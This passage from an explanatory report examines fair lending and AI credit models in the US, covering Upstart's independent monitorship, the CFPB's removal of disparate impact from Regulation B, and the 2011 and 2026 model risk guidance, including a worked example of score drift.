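The signatories misdescribed the $765 million total, which covered lenders of all kinds, including face-to-face lenders. The gap at online lenders using algorithms was about 40 percent smaller. In the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022, the researchers lowered the total to just over $450 million. They also found that online lenders' disparities were similar to other lenders' on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on some government-insured loans. The study thus supports the claim that algorithms can reproduce a disparity, but not that they make it worse.

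A disparity in interest rates may partly reflect how borrowers choose to pay. Borrowers can pay an upfront charge, called discount points, for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, studied government-insured mortgages for which they could see rates, points and fees. Minority borrowers paid higher rates but less in points, and the two differences offset each other.

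### The monitoring of Upstart

In 2017 and 2020, the CFPB sent "no-action letters" to Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price personal loans. The letters stated that the bureau did not intend to take action over Upstart's model. The bureau published Upstart's own results, in which the model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. The signatories complained that the bureau had not replicated the analysis.

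Upstart's model also considered education. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center submitted applications that differed only in the college attended. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Comparing two colleges can't establish a disparity across all applicants, but it prompted a fuller investigation. Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund agreed to have Relman Colfax independently monitor the model. By the time of the 2021 letter, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by average entrance exam scores and had adjusted how the model treated institutions that mainly serve minority students.

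The monitor then applied the three steps to the model, found that Black applicants had a markedly lower approval rate, and looked for less discriminatory versions. In their final report, published in March 2024, the monitor's lawyers wrote that they and Upstart had reached an impasse over whether the company should adopt an alternative that reduced the disparity but might predict slightly less well. This was the choice between models A and B, and it went unresolved even though the company cooperated and the testers were experts.

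The monitor also warned that if a lender's marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants, a fair approval model does little to help them. Upstart endorsed that point six months later by signing the 2024 letter, which cites it. The letter's signatories asked the CFPB to clarify when and how often lenders must search for alternatives, but did not ask how much accuracy lenders must give up.

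### The federal retreat

The CFPB briefly did much of what the 2021 signatories had wanted. In its June 2024 fair lending report, the bureau said robust testing should include "searches for and implementation of less discriminatory alternatives". In January 2025, it reported that examiners had found credit card lenders whose scoring models produced disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners had used openly available software to build possible alternative models that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well. The bureau told the lenders to test their models and look for alternatives. It did not name the lenders or publish the size of the disparities, so outsiders could not check its findings.

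On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and to stop prioritizing its enforcement. In July, the OCC removed disparate impact from its fair lending examination handbook and told examiners to stop looking for it. The FDIC removed it from its manual in August.

The CFPB then proposed changes to Regulation B on November 13, 2025, as the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026) recounts. The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts lending programs designed for disadvantaged groups.

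The legal dispute is about what Congress meant in ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the CFPB concluded that these words do not refer to the effects of an action. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that statute also forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable, but ECOA has no similar phrase. However, the passage that the CFPB deleted from Regulation B had stood for decades and relied on evidence from ECOA's legislative history that Congress intended an effects test.

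NFHA's lawsuit against the rule will be slow. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies in the meantime, and written arguments are scheduled until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), another legal blog. Its writers expect the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and think the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. Two of NFHA's fellow plaintiffs, the consultancy BLDS and the testing vendor SolasAI, also have a business interest in the outcome. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

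While the rule stands, a lender choosing between models A and B can no longer cite Regulation B as a reason to prefer model B, and one of the ten White applicants per thousand who lose out might accuse the lender of disparate treatment. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but that law doesn't cover most credit cards, car loans or personal loans like Upstart's.

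State law fills some of the gap. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for disparate impact. The disputed variables included the average loan default rate at an applicant's college.

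## Discrimination as a model risk, and how regulators should supervise it

The Massachusetts attorney general acted against Earnest only after the company had used its model on real applicants. The signatories wanted federal examiners to catch untested models earlier, and they thought banks already had most of the processes needed. Since 2011, banks had been running programs to find models that were wrong or misused. The signatories' most important request was that banks also use these programs to look for harm to consumers.

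### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers all the models a bank relies on, from loan underwriting to capital planning. It describes two main ways a model can cause problems. The model may contain an error, for instance in its data or code, or the bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a model of credit card customers to car loans.

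The main safeguard is "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people criticize the model. They need a reason to find faults, the skill to find them and enough standing in the bank to have them fixed. The agencies warned that a model's own users make poor critics because they rarely object to results that benefit them.

The agencies also told banks to validate each model, generally using people who had not built it and had no stake in whether it passed. Validators were to examine the design and data, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. The agencies expected a review at least once a year. A bank was supposed to rebuild a model if its errors consistently exceeded the bank's limits.

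The agencies defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused models. They didn't say who would suffer these consequences, but their examples were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. They also wrote that the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk. The signatories concluded that the definition covered risk to the bank and not to the consumer. They wanted the agencies to add "the risk of discriminatory or inequitable outcomes" to it.

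A bank could already count discrimination under the old definition, since lawsuits cost money and damage reputations, but it would count only the harm to itself. Suppose a faulty credit card model refuses 2,000 people who would have repaid, and each pays $300 more to borrow elsewhere. Together they lose $600,000. If the bank sees a 1 percent chance of a $5 million settlement, its expected legal cost is $50,000, so it might reasonably give this model less attention than one whose errors are likely to cost it $200,000. The signatories' definition would reverse that order because it also counts the applicants' losses.

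### Why the signatories wanted to combine the reviews

In their answer to question 13, the signatories gave four reasons why model risk management helps a fair lending review.

- **Data.** Validators check a model's data, so they may notice that it contains too few people from some groups.
- **Business need.** Validation shows whether a model does its job, which a lender must establish to defend a disparity.
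- **Timing.** Banks already review models on a schedule. The signatories wanted fair lending reviews at least as often, because a change in who applies can create a new disparity.
- **Method.** Fair lending reviewers can borrow the validators' standards, including their independence, their treatment of vendors' models and the performance tolerances that the signatories wanted to use in choosing between models.

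The point about data is weaker than it looks. The Federal Reserve and the OCC asked whether data were reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio or of market conditions. If a bank has hardly any Black borrowers, data that include hardly any may represent its portfolio very well. A validator would instead have to ask whom the bank could be lending to.

The signatories wanted testing to start at a model's conception and to be done by independent people. These demands are in tension, because developers are best placed to try out fairer versions while they build a model but are also the least independent people available. The 2011 guidance offers a sensible compromise by letting developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviews it critically.

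The signatories also asked for a fair lending equivalent of an April 2021 statement in which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC explained how model risk principles apply to systems for detecting money laundering. The Bank Policy Institute liked that statement because it stressed banks' flexibility and confirmed that the guidance did not have the force of law. A fair lending statement that did the same might have disappointed the signatories.

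### The banks' answers

In answer to question 13, the institute said that model risk principles have historically not applied directly to fair lending, with one exception. Regulation B has its own criteria for a statistically sound credit scoring system, including good data, accepted statistical methods and periodic revalidation. A lender whose system meets the criteria may take some account of an applicant's age. The institute otherwise considered the two activities "distinct", though it said that they "work in tandem" and that model risk management helps banks identify which models need a fair lending review.

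With this, the institute conceded much of the signatories' practical case. If the two reviews already work together, the redefinition would mostly affect how much attention a bank gives to harms that cost it little. The institute did not argue directly against the redefinition, but it opposed new regulatory expectations for AI in general.

A stronger argument for keeping the two apart is based on how the agencies divide their work. Examiners rate a bank's financial soundness separately from its compliance with consumer law. At banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the CFPB examines compliance with ECOA, while another agency examines model risk. If discrimination became a model risk, two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model. Merging the reviews might also put statisticians in charge of legal questions they know little about.

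However, the OCC had already combined the two subjects in its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which had an appendix titled "Safety and Soundness and Compliance Issues on Credit Scoring Models". Separate agencies can also coordinate their findings, and the bank has only one model to fix.

The word "inequitable" was a bigger problem. The signatories called systems "non-discriminatory" if they had no disparate treatment or disparate impact, and "equitable" if they promoted equitable outcomes, particularly by addressing historical discrimination. A lawful model could therefore be inequitable. This standard goes beyond their argument that existing law supplies the framework, and it gives a validator nothing clear to test against.

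Even the term "discriminatory outcomes" needs a measure. The Consumer Bankers Association (2021), which represents retail banks, listed three possibilities: equal approval rates for each group, equal predicted default rates among approved borrowers, and equally precise predictions of default. It said that a model can hardly satisfy all three at once. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose predicted risk of default is below 10 percent, and 60 of 100 White applicants but 42 of 100 Black applicants qualify. To equalize approvals, the lender must accept 18 riskier Black applicants, refuse 18 White applicants who met the standard, or do some of each. The test in disparate impact law is whether there are less discriminatory alternatives, not whether outcomes are equal, so the signatories' definition would have worked better if it had referred to that test.

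The bankers' groups also pointed out that the 2011 guidance didn't apply to nonbank lenders. The Consumer Bankers Association wanted the guidance extended to these lenders, and the Bank Policy Institute wanted the CFPB to hold them to Regulation B's criteria. Both groups had a competitive interest in this, but they were right that the guidance left a gap. Redefining model risk would have affected a nonbank platform such as Upstart only indirectly, through the banks that use its model.

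At least one trade group took a position on testing close to that of the signatories. The American Bankers Association (2021), whose members include banks of all sizes, opposed new regulations but asked all five agencies for joint guidance on disparate impact testing and the search for less discriminatory alternatives. It said that small banks lacked the expertise to test models and that consultants were costly. It also said that some vendors refused to check whether a model would still predict well without certain variables, which might force a bank to drop the vendor.

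### Watching for drift

A model that passes its tests can become less reliable as the pool of applicants changes. Lenders often watch for this with the population stability index, which compares the current distribution of scores with the distribution when they built the model. For each band of scores, the lender subtracts the old share of applicants from the new share, then multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum across all bands. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 indicates slight drift, 0.1 to 0.2 minor drift, and above 0.2 significant drift.

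The signatories doubted these thresholds, especially for changes in a model's individual inputs. They also noted that sorting scores into bands loses information, that gaps in the data can make the index meaningless, and that a lender may wait years to learn whether borrowers repay. They asked for research and a policy statement instead of proposing better thresholds.

For fair lending there is a further problem, which an invented example can show. Suppose that all groups had the same spread of scores at first, and that one group, a tenth of all applicants, then starts scoring much lower:

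| Score band | When built | All applicants now | The small group now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 34% | 70% |
| Middle | 40% | 38% | 20% |
| High | 30% | 28% | 10% |
| Stability index | | 0.007 | 0.70 |

The overall index is far below the first threshold, but the small group's index is more than three times the level that counts as significant. A bank following ordinary monitoring practice could miss this unless it also calculated the index by group.

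### The supervision the signatories wanted

The signatories thought ordinary examiners could not judge these matters alone. They wanted specialists in AI and fair lending to review lenders' models and attend every agency meeting about modeling, including those on enforcement and new rules.

Examiners would look beyond the model to the lender's compliance management system, meaning its board oversight, policies, training, monitoring and complaint handling. Discrimination can also arise outside the model, for example from a minimum loan size or from a loan officer who overrides the model's refusals more often for applicants like himself. The signatories wanted the strength of the system to match how heavily the lender relied on AI and how risky that use was.

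The signatories wanted examiners to issue a Matter Requiring Attention if the system was weak, even if nobody had yet shown that the lender broke the law. Poor documentation or an unreliable method of explaining decisions could be enough. For actual violations, they wanted the agencies to use all their enforcement powers, including referrals to the Justice Department. The American Bankers Association also wanted better-trained examiners, but didn't want them to become "overly academic or prescriptive". It suggested reviewing groups of banks together so that examiners would apply the rules consistently.

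The request that lenders publish their self-assessments was more radical. Publication would let outside researchers check the models, which would make regulators' resources go further, and would make it easier for consumers to sue. But a lender that expects plaintiffs to read its self-assessment has a reason to write a bland one, or to test less. The comparison with public mortgage data is also imperfect, because those data record what a lender did, not what it thinks it did wrong. Confidential reports to regulators, with published summaries, would have reduced this problem.

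The signatories had held up the European Union's draft AI Act as a model. It would also have required providers of credit scoring systems to certify them before release. The EU adopted the law in 2024, kept credit scoring in the high-risk category, and added a duty for lenders using such systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and notify a regulator of the results. These requirements are close to what the signatories had asked of American regulators, though the law does not require lenders to publish the full assessment. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

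### No action plan, but a rule on home valuations

By late 2026, the five agencies had published neither the action plan nor the joint policy statement on AI and fair lending. The nearest equivalent was an April 2023 joint statement by the CFPB, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that existing laws apply to automated systems. The other four agencies that had issued the 2021 request did not sign it. The CFPB also acted alone, notably in its circulars on the reasons lenders give applicants they refuse.

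In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that financial regulators mainly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. It recommended that the NCUA extend its model risk guidance to more of the models credit unions use. It also repeated its advice that Congress let the NCUA examine credit unions' technology vendors.

The agencies came closest to the signatories' main idea in a narrower 2024 rule, issued with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, on automated valuation models, the software that estimates what a home is worth. Congress had required quality controls for these models in 2010 and listed four aims, such as protecting the data from manipulation. It allowed the agencies to add others, and they added compliance with nondiscrimination laws. Mortgage lenders, including nonbanks, must therefore have policies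 and controls for discrimination as well as accuracy.

The rule took effect on October 1, 2025. It is binding, unlike the 2011 guidance, but it lets each lender design its own controls and doesn't prescribe a test for disparate impact. It also depends on what the nondiscrimination laws forbid, so the end of disparate impact under ECOA narrows it, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to home valuations.

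### The 2026 model risk guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance. The CFPB and the NCUA did not take part. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), model risk is "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". Other changes also affect the signatories' arguments:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
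|---|---|---|
| Model risk | "Adverse consequences", with reputational damage among the examples | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Rigor matters more than organizational structure, though challengers still need enough independence to be objective |
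| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

The added word "financial" makes it much harder to argue that harm to consumers counts as model risk in its own right. A bank can still count the cost of being sued for discrimination, but that cost depends on the law, and the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B three months later. A disparity in a credit card model now carries less legal risk for the bank, and so less model risk, even if the bank refuses the same people.

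The agencies also weakened the signatories' argument about timing, because without an annual review, a fair lending review has no fixed schedule to follow. Other parts of the argument still hold, because the agencies still describe effective challenge and performance thresholds and expect banks to understand and monitor vendors' models, even if the vendor withholds the code. A bank can use all of this to build fair lending into its model reviews.

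Examiners have less power to insist that lenders follow the guidance. The agencies wrote that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) rules out criticism for noncompliance "alone". Under either wording, an examiner who finds an untested credit model needs to identify a legal violation or an unsafe practice before objecting.

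The $30 billion threshold excludes most American banks, including the small ones that are most likely to buy a model they cannot inspect. But the agencies said the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous or complex enough to create significant risk, or if it does business beyond traditional community banking.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies called them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a machine learning model that predicts default from an applicant's finances, but not to a chatbot that interviews the applicant. The fair lending laws apply to the lender in both cases.

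The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdraws two documents the signatories had relied on. The first is the 1997 credit scoring bulletin, which they had cited for the principle that lenders may not use close proxies to divide applicants into groups. Disparate treatment remains illegal, but lenders and examiners have lost a plain statement of how the rule applies to scoring models. The second is the 2021 statement on money laundering, which the signatories had used as a precedent for a statement on fair lending.

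In the same bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue another request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including the generative and agentic systems left out of the guidance.

By autumn, the public discussion had moved toward safety and security. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The signatories had made much the same argument about discrimination five years earlier. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. The example questions they gave were about Chinese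 technology, AI agents in cyber defense and banks' ability to control increasingly autonomous systems.
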